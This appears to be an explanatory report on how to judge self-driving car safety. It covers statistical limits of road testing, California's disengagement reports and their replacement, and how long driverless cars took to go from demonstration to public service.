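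Littlewood and Strigini put the limit of testing in a form that is easy to remember. Consider an observer who has no prior opinion about a system and sees it run for *t* hours without failure. On their assumptions, the chance that it will run for at least another *s* hours is

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

After 1,000 clean hours, the system therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first need to see a billion clean hours. If the test can last only 1,000 hours and the requirement is even odds of a million hours without failure, nearly all the confidence has to come from sources other than the test.

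Their argument allows for highly reliable software. They mention the Bell telephone network's switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. Operators could know this because very many switches had been in use. Before such a record exists, a designer can avoid depending on extreme reliability. Under British guidelines for nuclear power, for example, assessors were never to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, which led designers back to separate backup systems. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 also acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability with statistical tests.

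For less demanding jobs, testing alone can show that a system is reliable enough. About 300 trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is at most one in 100, which would satisfy many restaurants that want a delivery robot.

### What earlier evidence can add

Strigini later worked with Zhao, Salako and others on a partial answer, conservative Bayesian inference. Bayesian methods start with a degree of belief and update it as results arrive. They are risky when there are few or no failures, because the conclusion then depends heavily on the starting belief, and engineers can rarely justify every detail of that belief. In the conservative version, engineers specify only a small part of it, and the method fills in the rest in the way least favourable to the system.

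Zhao and colleagues apply this method to the RAND problem. Suppose that before any road tests, engineers are 90% confident that their car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. If the tests then produce no deaths, the least favourable assumption consistent with this belief is a 90% chance that the car is exactly 100 times safer and a 10% chance that it is very slightly worse than a human driver.

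1. The starting odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the safe car. The goal of 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so the evidence has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1.
2. Both cars could drive *n* miles without a death, but the safe car is more likely to do so. The ratio of the two chances is about *e* to the power *n* × (*p* − *ε*), where *p* is the human death rate per mile and *ε* is one hundredth of it.
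3. This ratio reaches 2.1 when *n* is about 69 million miles.

The strong starting belief therefore cuts the requirement from 275 million miles to 69 million. If the engineers start with only 10% confidence, the odds begin at 1 to 9, the evidence has to multiply them by 171, and the requirement rises to 476 million miles.

"95% confidence" means different things in the two calculations. In the RAND calculation, it means that a car worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of a failure-free run that long. In the Bayesian one, it means that the car has a 95% probability of meeting the limit, given the starting belief and the test results.

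The result depends on whether the 90% is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety system that is separate from the car's machine learning and can, for example, bring the car to a safe stop. Engineers can check such a system with established methods. They can also look at how often similar systems, after similar checks, turned out to have no dangerous faults. But Zhao and colleagues concede that finding support for beliefs this strong needs more research. A sceptic can reasonably reply that the hard part is now justifying the engineers' initial confidence instead of testing the car on the road.

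After one death, the conservative method needs 3.9 billion miles to support a death rate of about 0.4 per 100 million miles, even with 90% initial confidence. A standard Bayesian calculation that starts with every rate equally likely needs 1.15 billion. Under the conservative method, no number of failure-free miles can justify a claim that the car is better than the engineers' original goal, because the engineers gave no reason to believe it.

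An assessor who tries to use a failure log conservatively can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion if the log doesn't record which kind of failure each one was. Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe this problem in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. They study software that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger.

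### Estimating the chance of something new

A run without failures can still contain useful information about the situations that the system has not yet met. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed a simple way to extract it, which Good published in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total observations

Suppose a delivery robot has passed 200 obstacles without a failure, and its engineers sort them into kinds.

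| Obstacles | Number of kinds | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Parked vans | 1 | 90 |
| Open gates | 1 | 50 |
| Dogs | 1 | 24 |
| Kinds seen twice each | 9 | 18 |
| Kinds seen once each | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 30 | 200 |

Of the 200 obstacles the robot has met, 18 were the only one of their kind, so the estimated chance that the next obstacle will be of a new kind is 18/200, or about 9%. This works because if we removed one of the 200 observations at random, there would be a 9% chance that the other 199 included no obstacle of the same kind.

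The estimate also gives the right answer for Koopman's imaginary billion-mile road test. In the case with 1,000 equally common kinds of surprise, the cars meet about 1,000 surprises, and about 370 kinds turn up exactly once. The estimated chance that the next surprise is new is about 37%, which matches the true chance because about 37% of the kinds are still unseen.

A new kind of obstacle will not necessarily cause a failure. If the robot handles nine in ten unfamiliar obstacles safely, new kinds will cause failures at only about 0.9% of obstacles. The estimate depends on how engineers sort obstacles into kinds. If they list every breed of dog separately, they will find more kinds that appear only once. The estimate works best when they group situations that require the same response.

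### More trials in clean conditions

All of these methods assume that test conditions match the conditions of use, including how often each situation appears. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) states that its calculations are for testing that statistically matches expected use. Thomas (2016) made a similar point in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to an engineers' mailing list. A colleague had summarised the RAND result for crashes as a number of miles, and Thomas added that those miles must be driven "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as those of human drivers. Koopman called the RAND report "a dated paper" on the same list in December 2025, because researchers have since explored many limits to such calculations.

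Even a little doubt about whether earlier test results still apply can add millions of miles of testing. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a company has driven the 69 million miles it needs in one city and wants to operate in another. If the company is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs no further tests. If it is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and if it is 80% sure, about 170 million. The same figures apply to a software update in the same city.

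When a test leaves out a condition altogether, extra trials do not help. Imagine a warehouse robot that never drops a load on a dry floor but drops one on 20% of trips across a wet floor. The floor is wet for 5% of trips, so the robot drops a load on 1% of all trips. Its maker tests it only on dry floors and applies the rule of three.

| Dry trials, all successful | Apparent 95% upper limit | True failure rate in use |
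|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 1% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

Increasing the number of trials from 20 to 30,000 turns a vague but correct limit into a precise one that is wrong by a factor of 100. If the maker had instead watched 300 ordinary trips, including wet ones, it would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one dropped load.

An analyst who knew that 5% of trips were on wet floors could not justify an upper limit below 5% on the overall failure rate from any number of dry trials, because the robot might fail on every wet trip. Twenty wet trials would be far more informative. This robot would have a 99% chance of dropping at least one load during them. If a better robot completed all 20, the overall limit would fall to about 0.7%.

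## What do California's disengagement reports show about self-driving cars?

Since 2014 California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report each year how often the cars disengage. Journalists and campaigners use the reports to rank the companies. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which publishes them, objects to this use and repeated in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

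### What the companies had to report

Each company had to report how many disengagements (failures of the technology or necessary takeovers by the safety driver) occurred in the twelve months to 30 November, where and in what circumstances each happened, and how many miles its cars drove in autonomous mode, as California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024) explains. Companies that didn't file could lose their permits. In February 2021 the DMV suspended Kaizr for testing on public roads without submitting a report, according to The Robot Report.

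California's reporting rule did not cover simulation, private roads or testing in other states. It also left out systems that a driver has to supervise at all times, which are those below level 3 on the industry's scale of driving automation. The analyst Sam Abuelsamid, quoted by Detroit News, pointed out in 2021 that Tesla had reported no test miles, although its customers were trying out its self-driving software.

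The most important exclusion was driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs for a full commercial service. As a company's cars got good enough to carry paying customers, the reports left out more of their driving. Total test miles fell from 9.07 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), and test miles without a driver fell by 83%. In the last quarter of 2025, Waymo fulfilled 95.5% of the 3.9 million trips customers requested, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*. It therefore completed more trips in those three months than the number of test miles used to calculate its disengagement figure for the whole year. A 2024 bill, California Legislature's *CA AB3061*, would have extended disengagement reporting to deployed vehicles.

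Companies also had some freedom in deciding what to count. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) says California's definition covers only "certain safety-relevant disengagements". But California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, published when the department abolished the rule, describes it as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. If the regulator and the company with the most test miles understood the rule so differently, other companies probably did too. Brad Templeton, who once advised Google's car project, guessed in 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* that companies reporting more than about 2,000 miles per disengagement were trying to count only true safety events, while those reporting fewer might not be.

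### Eleven years of figures

The usual measure is miles per disengagement, which is a company's autonomous test miles divided by its disengagements. A higher figure is better.

| Year | Waymo | Cruise | Zoox | Nuro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 5,318 (last quarter, one category only) | – | – | – |
| 2016 | 5,128 | – | – | – |
| 2017 | 5,596 | over 1,000 | – | – |
| 2018 | 11,017 | 5,205 | – | – |
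| 2019 | about 13,200 | 12,221 | – | 2,022 |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 28,520 | 1,627 | – |
| 2021 | about 7,900 | about 42,000 | about 7,800 | – |
| 2022 | about 17,000 | about 96,000 | – | – |
| 2023 | 17,311 | higher than Waymo | – | – |
| 2024 | lower than in 2025 | – | lower than in 2025 | 2,044 |
| 2025 | 19,234 | – | 60,682 | 646 |

These figures are based on the DMV's data, but companies and news outlets calculated most of them. The Robot Report gave Waymo's for 2016 and 2017, and Waymo (2019) published its own for 2018. The 2019 figure is converted from the lowest rate in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), 76 disengagements per million miles. The source for 2021 is a Verge article copied by techyes, which lists 292 Waymo disengagements. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Mixed Messages on MaaS Market Readiness* covers 2023, and Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers* covers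 2025, when Waymo had 174 disengagements in 3,346,709 miles. The DMV supplies reports more than two years old only on request, but the early years can be checked in Tan's (2022) archive, *04 CA DMV Mileage and Disengagement Reports*.

Google, whose car project later became Waymo, separated disengagements by category in its first report rather than giving a single total. According to Consumer Watchdog, Google said that miles driven per disengagement in one category had risen from 785 in late 2014 to 5,318 in late 2015. Google also listed 69 times over 14 months that a test driver decided to take over to ensure safety, according to Automotive Fleet.

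An average American drives about 13,476 miles a year, according to *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019). At that rate, a Waymo test car would have disengaged about once every ten months in 2018 and about once every 17 months in 2025.

Some of the best figures depend on very few events. Cruise's 2022 figure of 96,000 miles per disengagement came from nine disengagements in about 863,000 miles. If disengagements happen at random, nine events are compatible with a true average of about 50,000 to 210,000 miles. Zoox's 2025 figure came from 20 disengagements, which gives a range of about 39,000 to 99,000 miles. Small differences between the leading companies may therefore be due to chance.

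Pooling the whole industry's data avoids the problem of small numbers, but the average would mostly describe companies that were far from running a service. *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* (Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban, 2025) analysed about 39,000 disengagements, nearly all from 2019 to 2022. Toyota, Apple and Mercedes-Benz accounted for 61% of them and Waymo for less than 3%.

### Why Waymo's figure fell after 2020

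Between 2020 and 2021, Waymo's miles per disengagement fell by almost three quarters. Inside Autonomous Vehicles reported that the company dropped from first place to seventh while its test miles nearly quadrupled to more than 2.3 million. Bad luck can't explain the fall, because at the 2020 rate Waymo would have had about 77 disengagements over the 2021 distance instead of 292.

Waymo was moving to a new generation of vehicle, the electric Jaguar I-Pace. The market research firm IDTechEx found that Waymo had also greatly increased its testing in San Francisco, and commented that "not all miles are equal". Engineers had to find and fix the new vehicle's faults while driving it on some of the most difficult streets in the state, so the car's ability on any given street could have been rising while the published figure fell.

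Suppose a company drives 100,000 test miles a year, and its car disengages once every 20,000 miles in quiet suburbs and once every 2,000 miles in the city centre. The company would report about 5 disengagements if it tested only in the suburbs and about 50 if it tested only in the city centre.

| Test year | Suburban miles and disengagements | City miles and disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
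|---|---|---|---|
| Original car, mostly suburbs | 80,000 miles, 4 events | 20,000 miles, 10 events | 7,143 |
| Car twice as good on both roads, mostly city | 40,000 miles, 1 event | 60,000 miles, 15 events | 6,250 |
| Car twice as bad on both roads, only suburbs | 100,000 miles, 10 events | None | 10,000 |

The better car's figure is an eighth lower than the original's because the company did more of its testing in the city. Avoiding the city altogether raised the worse car's figure to 40% above the original's.

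An analyst could correct for this by calculating a rate for each type of road and combining the rates in fixed proportions. If every car drove 80% of its miles in the suburbs, the better car would score 14,286 and the worse car 3,571, ranking them correctly. Analysts can't make this correction with California's reports, which give the type of road for each disengagement but not the miles driven on each type.

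Even the 2018 comparison of Waymo and Cruise was doubtful for this reason. Waymo's figure was twice as high, but Cruise tested only in downtown San Francisco. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches*, which estimates how many remote operators a robotaxi fleet would need, sensibly used Cruise's rate for city driving instead of the industry's best rate.

Nuro's figure fell by 68% in 2025, from 2,044 miles to 646. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, took this as evidence that Nuro's technology was not fit for the robotaxi service it was planning with Uber. That may be right, but Nuro was also preparing a new robotaxi with the carmaker Lucid, and a change of vehicle could have lowered its figure, as it had lowered Waymo's. The totals alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

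### The case against the measure, and the case for it

The companies ranked by disengagements were among the measure's harshest critics. In 2020 Waymo said on Twitter that the measure gave no "relevant insights" into its system's capabilities and didn't distinguish Waymo from its competitors. Kyle Vogt, the founder of Cruise, called it "a myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use. Claims Journal (2020) reported both objections. Aurora, another developer, called the measure "misguided", according to a Verge article copied by thevergetoday.

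Waymo and Cruise were not always consistent in their criticism. A year before its complaint, Waymo advertised that its disengagement rate had halved and wrote that the reports help the state understand how well a self-driving car "is doing its job". Cruise publicised its figure of 28,520 miles per disengagement a year after Vogt's remark. But their criticisms were largely right, and independent researchers made similar ones.

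A disengagement depends on what a person decides to do. Abuelsamid explained that each company has its own instructions for safety drivers, some more conservative than others. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble will look worse than one that tells them to wait and see whether the car recovers, even if the cars are identical. Waiting is also more dangerous, so a company that wants a better figure has a reason to take more risk. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that if the car does something hazardous but the driver doesn't react, there is no disengagement to report.

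The count also gives a trivial event the same weight as a near-crash. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* compares 2019's lowest rate, 76 disengagements per million miles, with an estimated 4.7 crashes per million miles for US cars in 2018, a ratio of about 16 to one. The self-driving cars were more dangerous than human drivers if more than one in 16 disengagements would have ended in a crash, but might already have been safer if fewer would have, leaving aside crashes that happened without a disengagement. The reports contain too little detail to show what the share was. Waymo tried to find out for its own cars by simulating what would have happened if the driver had not taken over, but outsiders can't repeat that analysis without the company's data.

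A disengagement also doesn't necessarily mean that a driverless car would have failed. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, told Harris that it would be important to know whether Waymo's system could have responded to a fault by pulling off the road. The system can instead hand over control when there is a safety driver.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the general mistake as treating data collected for monitoring as if they were designed for comparison. Before comparing two systems, an analyst should establish that the counted event reflects the ability in question, that both systems had the same opportunity to fail, that they worked in similar conditions, and that their operators recorded events the same way. California's reports do not guarantee any of these.

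The main argument for the reports is that there was usually no other public data. Claims Journal (2018) observed that other states attracted test programmes by not asking for such disclosures. Abuelsamid called the data "largely meaningless" but also "the only publicly available metric we have". Unlike a company's demonstration film, the reports included failures and covered a whole year, and companies faced a legal penalty for not filing them.

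Disengagement reports could also be informative when companies' figures differed greatly. In 2020 Aurora reported 330 miles per disengagement and Waymo almost 30,000. Differences in drivers' instructions could not plausibly explain a factor of 90 by themselves, although differences in roads and purposes could have contributed. Templeton called disengagements "a messy statistic" in 4brad's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*, but thought only Waymo's and Cruise's 2018 numbers suggested real capability.

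The descriptions of individual events were probably more useful than the totals. Of Waymo's 63 disengagements in 2017, 19 followed an unwanted manoeuvre, 16 a perception problem and 13 a hardware problem, according to The Robot Report. Only one was due to another road user's recklessness. If later reports had used the same categories, outsiders could have tracked which kinds of fault were disappearing.

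### Did the ranking predict who would run a driverless service?

The ranking by miles per disengagement worked as a rough filter. Waymo came first and Cruise second in both 2018 and 2020, and they became the first two companies to run driverless taxi services for the public in California. A forecaster who ignored every company with a figure in the hundreds would have missed little in that market, though one of those companies, Aurora, later began driverless freight runs in Texas.

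Among the serious contenders, a company's rank by miles per disengagement was a poor predictor of its later success. In 2021 six companies ranked above Waymo, which later built by far the largest service in the state. Zoox drove only 1,627 miles per disengagement in 2020, about a twentieth of Waymo's figure, but opened a driverless service to the public in 2025. By then its figure was three times Waymo's, although its service was much smaller.

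Cruise is the clearest example of how these reports can mislead. It drove more miles per disengagement than Waymo for three years in a row, and more than five times as many in 2022. In October 2023 the DMV suspended its driverless permits after a crash, and Cruise never returned to driverless taxi service.

Part of the reason is that the reports measured a different activity. In the 2023 reporting year, Cruise drove about 580,000 test miles with safety drivers and more than two million without them, according to the Edge AI and Vision Alliance. When a driverless car makes a mistake that a safety driver would have corrected, there is no takeover to count as a disengagement. Cruise had reported no disengagements in its 6,365 driverless miles in 2021. That record looks more reassuring than it is, because most of the events the measure was designed to count require a safety driver.

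Total test miles would have predicted which companies launched a service at least as well as disengagements did. Waymo ranked seventh by disengagements in 2021, but it and Cruise drove 80% of all the miles reported for that year. In 2025 Waymo and Zoox each drove more than a million test miles, and Nuro drove about 158,000. Mileage is a poor measure of safety, but a company that pays for millions of test miles probably has the money and determination to launch a service. There have been so few launches that this pattern could be a coincidence.

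### What has replaced disengagement reports

In February 2026 the DMV said it planned to replace disengagement reporting. It had proposed new rules in April 2025 and revised them twice after public consultation, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The state adopted the final rules on 28 April 2026, as California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) set 26 August as the start of monthly reporting and 30 September as the deadline for the first quarterly reports.

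| New measure | What counts | Where it applies to robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from driving reliably | Testing with a driver |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car gets stuck and needs to be moved | Driverless testing and commercial service |
| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Both kinds of testing |
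| Miles travelled | Distance in autonomous mode | Testing and commercial service |
| Crashes | Crashes in California that companies must report under a federal order | Testing and commercial service |
| Traffic violations | A police officer issues a notice of noncompliance | Testing and commercial service |

The DMV's stated reason was that disengagements often happened for routine or discretionary reasons and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Developers had made the same argument in the consultation and opposed any expansion of disengagement reporting.

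The biggest improvement is that companies now have to report immobilisations and miles from commercial service, where most robotaxi trips happen. An immobilisation report must give the length of the stop and note whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, stopped on rail tracks or was stuck near others from the same fleet. These details would help analysts distinguish a minor delay from an incident like the San Francisco power cut, when hundreds of Waymo cars stalled. Hard braking is also useful because a company can measure it automatically, without asking why a driver took over. But it does not always indicate a fault, since a car may brake hard to avoid someone else's mistake.

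The count of system failures still depends on judgement. Safety drivers started 77% of the disengagements that Kohanpour and colleagues studied. Under the new rule, a company has to report a driver's takeover only if a system failure prompted it. If every component is working but the car chooses a dangerous path, one company might report a failure and another might record a precaution. The rule, as adopted by the California DMV, does remove one kind of discretion, because companies must report a system failure even if their simulations predict that it would have done no harm.

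The rules also require most companies to complete 50,000 autonomous miles with a safety driver before driverless testing, and another 50,000 driverless miles before commercial deployment. According to Sidley, California will be the only state to require a specific number of miles. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that the car crashes less than about once every 17,000 miles, whereas US cars crash an estimated 4.7 times per million miles, or about once every 213,000 miles. The DMV therefore also asks for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough.

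In November 2026 the DMV banned Waymo's cars from state freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The ban followed incidents in which robotaxis drove through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo's disengagement figure for 2025, the last full year before the new rules, had been its best since 2020.

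## How long did self-driving cars take to get from demonstration to public service?

Self-driving cars took 5 to 25 years to get from demonstration to public service, depending on which demonstration is the starting point. In July 1995 a minivan steered itself across most of the United States, and in October 2015 a car carried a blind passenger through Austin with no driver aboard. In October 2020 Waymo became the first company to offer driverless taxis to the general public, in part of Phoenix, Arizona.

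### Two long drives in 1995

The minivan, Navlab 5, took Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University from Pittsburgh to San Diego. It steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles, according to the university's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015). The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5* notes that the researchers handled the throttle and brake. They also took the wheel when new asphalt had no lane markings, or when shadows or a low sun interfered with the software. They had developed the steering program only a few months earlier and wanted data from many kinds of road to improve it.

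In November 1995 a Mercedes built by Ernst Dickmanns's team in Munich controlled its speed as well as its steering over 1,600 km between Munich and Odense, in Denmark. Dyna-Vision's *A.3.8 Long distance drive VaMP 1995* gives a top speed of 180 km/h and a longest uninterrupted stretch of about 160 km. The car changed lanes more than 400 times, but the safety driver triggered each change because the car's cameras did not cover the road behind. At top speed the driver also had to look out for distant obstacles. The drive was still much closer to ordinary traffic than the team's 1987 test, which InsideEVs reports took place on a stretch of autobahn that had not yet opened.

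The percentage of the distance that a car drives by itself is a poor measure of progress. *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip* (Durbin, 2015) reported that a car from the supplier Delphi crossed the United States in 2015 and steered itself 99% of the time. That was one percentage point more than Navlab 5 achieved 20 years earlier, although Navlab 5 could not brake by itself. Most miles of a cross-country trip are easy, so the percentage was already near its ceiling in 1995.

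Cost also held the technology back. In *The long road to autonomous vehicles*, Freeman (2017) asked why the 1995 trip had not led to widespread use of autonomous cars, and experts answered that the technology was neither good enough nor affordable enough. A demonstration needs only one working car, so it can succeed even if that car is expensive.

### From an empty air base to public roads

In November 2007 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the next famous demonstration, the Urban Challenge, on uninhabited city streets at a former air force base in California. Driverless cars had to merge, overtake, park and take their turn at four-way stops. DARPA gave the teams a map of the roads two days ahead and a list of checkpoints five minutes before the start. Professional drivers in cars with safety cages supplied the other traffic, and a vehicle with an emergency-stop control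 followed each driverless car. Scientific American noted beforehand that the driverless cars would not meet any pedestrians or unpredictable taxi drivers.

Eleven cars started the 60-mile course and six finished, according to SPIE's *DARPA challenge video*. Officials stopped one of the others moments before it entered a building, and another pulled into a carport. If elimination was equally likely on every mile, a car would last about 100 miles on average. DARPA's conclusion that the race proved urban autonomous driving "could become a reality" is fair, but it gives no date.

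Google then recruited leaders from the top two teams, Sebastian Thrun and Chris Urmson. In 2009 its founders challenged the engineers to complete ten difficult 100-mile routes in California without human intervention. The engineers completed the first in December 2009 and the last in mid-2010, according to Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020). The routes were on public roads with real traffic, but Google still controlled much about the drives. A driver mapped each route in advance, according to eWeek's *Google Experimental Self-driving Cars Logged 140K Miles*, and a safety driver and a software engineer rode in the car. CBS News' *Robot Cars Invade Calif., on Orders From Google* reported that Google's cars had by then covered more than 140,000 miles with occasional human help, and that the company had no plan for marketing the system.

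In September 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the fleet had driven about 50,000 miles without a safety-critical intervention, and added, "But that's not good enough." Mountain View Voice (2012) also quotes him as saying that people had to take control from the software in construction zones. Because people were handling some of the hardest stretches, the 50,000 miles are not really comparable with the roughly 100 miles an Urban Challenge car would have lasted. In 2014 Google's cars still needed help with rain, fog and right turns on red.

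In October 2015, Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode from a park to a doctor's office in a small Google car called Firefly. X, the Alphabet laboratory that housed the project, calls this the world's first fully self-driving trip on public roads. There was no human driver, but this was a single trip on a short route that Google had picked.

### Phoenix in 2020 and 14 cities in 2026

Waymo, as Google's project was now called, began testing cars without anyone in the driver's seat in a Phoenix suburb in 2017. Its chief executive, John Krafcik, said that members of the public would ride in them within months. A small group of approved riders first did so about two years later, and the general public could do so after nearly three years.

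Meanwhile, after ten million test miles, Waymo (2018) was still trying to master merging into fast-moving traffic. Its cars chose the safest route even if this added a few minutes, and they might stop a few steps from the passenger's destination.

The service that opened in October 2020 covered about 50 square miles of mostly wide, dry suburban streets, and remote staff could advise the cars. TNW (2016) had reported that wide roads in sunshine were much easier for the cars, and that Urmson said in March 2016 he would not be surprised if people in certain areas got them first.

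| Demonstration | What people still did or controlled | Years until Phoenix |
|---|---|---|
| Navlab 5, July 1995 | Worked the pedals and chose highways | 25 |
| Munich–Odense, November 1995 | Triggered lane changes and watched for distant obstacles | 25 |
| Urban Challenge, November 2007 | Closed the streets, hired the other drivers and kept pedestrians out | 13 |
| Google's ten routes, completed mid-2010 | Mapped the routes and sat ready to take over | 10 |
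| Steve Mahan's ride, October 2015 | Picked one short route | 5 |

The delays get shorter partly because they are all measured to the same day, so they don't prove that later demonstrations were better guides. But the middle column is useful to a forecaster, because Waymo had to do without nearly everything listed there before it could open a service.

Expansion took several more years. Waymo did not open its San Francisco service to everyone until June 2024. By September 2026, Waymo was open to the public in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that month (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The cars carried no passenger for nearly half their miles, so mileage overstates how much useful transport they provide.

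Waymo discloses little about its fleet. Bloomberg's estimates, reported in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), add up to at least 3,600 cars nationally, including over 1,200 in San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix. The service areas listed for 12 metropolitan regions total about 3,900 square kilometres. In October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles (about 650 square kilometres), according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). That brings the total to around 4,500 square kilometres, or about 0.05% of US land. A far larger share of Americans live there, which is why Waymo chose those places.

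### Forecasts and what happened

Many forecasters set deadlines early enough to check. The table uses the latest date each forecast allowed. Unless otherwise noted, the outcome is the first service or product anywhere in the United States that roughly matches the forecast.

| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomerleau's team, 1995: fully autonomous driving in 10–20 years | 2015 | Phoenix service, October 2020 | 5 years |
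| General Motors, January 2008: driverless cars on the road around 2018 | 2018 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened driverless rides in San Francisco in early 2022 | 4 years, and only as taxis |
| Brin, September 2012: people able to experience the technology within five years | September 2017 | Phoenix service, October 2020 | 3 years |
| Nissan, August 2013: several affordable autonomous models | 2020 | No driverless model on sale | Not met |
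| Urmson, March 2015: eldest son will not need a licence in four and a half years | September 2019 | Phoenix service, October 2020 | 1 year at best |
| Ford, August 2016: a mass-produced robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | Ford shut down its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 | Not met |
| Musk, October 2016: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | An owner reported a supervised coast-to-coast drive without interventions at the end of 2025 | 8 years |
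| Musk, April 2019: over a million Teslas able to work as robotaxis | End of 2020 | First public rides with no Tesla employee in the car, January 2026 | 5 years, and the million not met |

Several of these delays depend on how the original forecast was worded. Mountain View Voice quotes Brin saying "you can count on one hand" the years until the public could "experience this". Waymo began giving rides to selected Phoenix residents in April 2017, with a safety driver at the wheel. If that counts as experiencing the technology, Brin's forecast came true five months before its five-year limit.

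In his talk *How a driverless car sees the road*, Urmson called the timing of self-driving cars "hard to say", then joked that his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would not get a driving licence. In 2019 he admitted that the boy had turned 16 and the hope had failed.

News reports can make a forecast bolder than the original. Xconomy's *When Self-Driving Cars Turn Corner, Other Autos Become Irrelevant* reported that Lyft's president, John Zimmer, predicted in September 2016 that most cars would be autonomous in five years. Zimmer's own essay predicted this only for most of Lyft's rides. Both versions were badly wrong, but Xconomy's would have required replacing most of the world's cars. In Scientific American's *What “Self-Driving” Cars Will Really Look Like*, Steven Shladover, a transport researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, warned of "a spiral of increasingly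 unrealistic expectations".

The researchers were much less overoptimistic than Musk. Pomerleau's team, Brin and Urmson predicted waits of four and a half to 20 years, and the actual waits were 1.2 to 1.6 times as long. Musk predicted a wait of just over a year for the cross-country drive and under two years for the robotaxis, and the actual waits were about eight and four times as long. Eight forecasts are too few to establish a general rule, and the ratios depend on what counts as fulfilling each forecast.

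Forecasts that specified the driving conditions were more accurate. In 2016 IEEE Spectrum reported that Google had changed its forecast for fully autonomous cars from within five years to between five and 30, depending on driving conditions. Public service in Phoenix, where conditions are easy, took slightly less than five years. Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* reported that in June 2019 Urmson, by then head of the self-driving company Aurora, expected robotaxis in a handful of cities in about five to ten years and everywhere in 30 to 50. Robotaxis reached a handful of cities near the early end of his range.

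### Sceptics who were also wrong

Some forecasts were too pessimistic, though the most conspicuous errors came from optimists. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard to program. Within six years, Google's test cars were driving on city streets. Templeton, who later advised the project, wrote in *Google robocar breakthrough*, on the blog Brad Ideas, that this had come sooner than he and many others had predicted.

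Another mistake was to assume that a car could not operate without a driver until it could drive everywhere. Human Transit's *Are Fully Driverless Vehicles Coming Soon?* argued that automation would eliminate the driver only at level 5, where the operational domain is unlimited. Waymo removed the driver at level 4 by restricting where its cars go. Xconomy reported in 2016 that some experts doubted fully autonomous vehicles would be road-ready within a decade. Ten years later, their doubts had proved correct for most American roads, but driverless cars were operating in parts of 14 cities.

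Even Jochem, who had crossed the country in Navlab 5, was slow to trust self-driving cars. He told Lindahl (2026) that five years earlier there was "no way" an urban trip would have seemed acceptable. At that point, the public had already been riding in driverless cars in suburban Phoenix for several months. Jochem now considers the cars about as good as human drivers in familiar cities.

In CBS News' *Are You Ready For Cars Driving Themselves?*, Thrun called General Motors' 2018 goal for self-driving cars technically attainable, but he was not confident that the cars would be in showrooms within a decade. His caution was justified, because none were in showrooms by then.

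### What went wrong after launch

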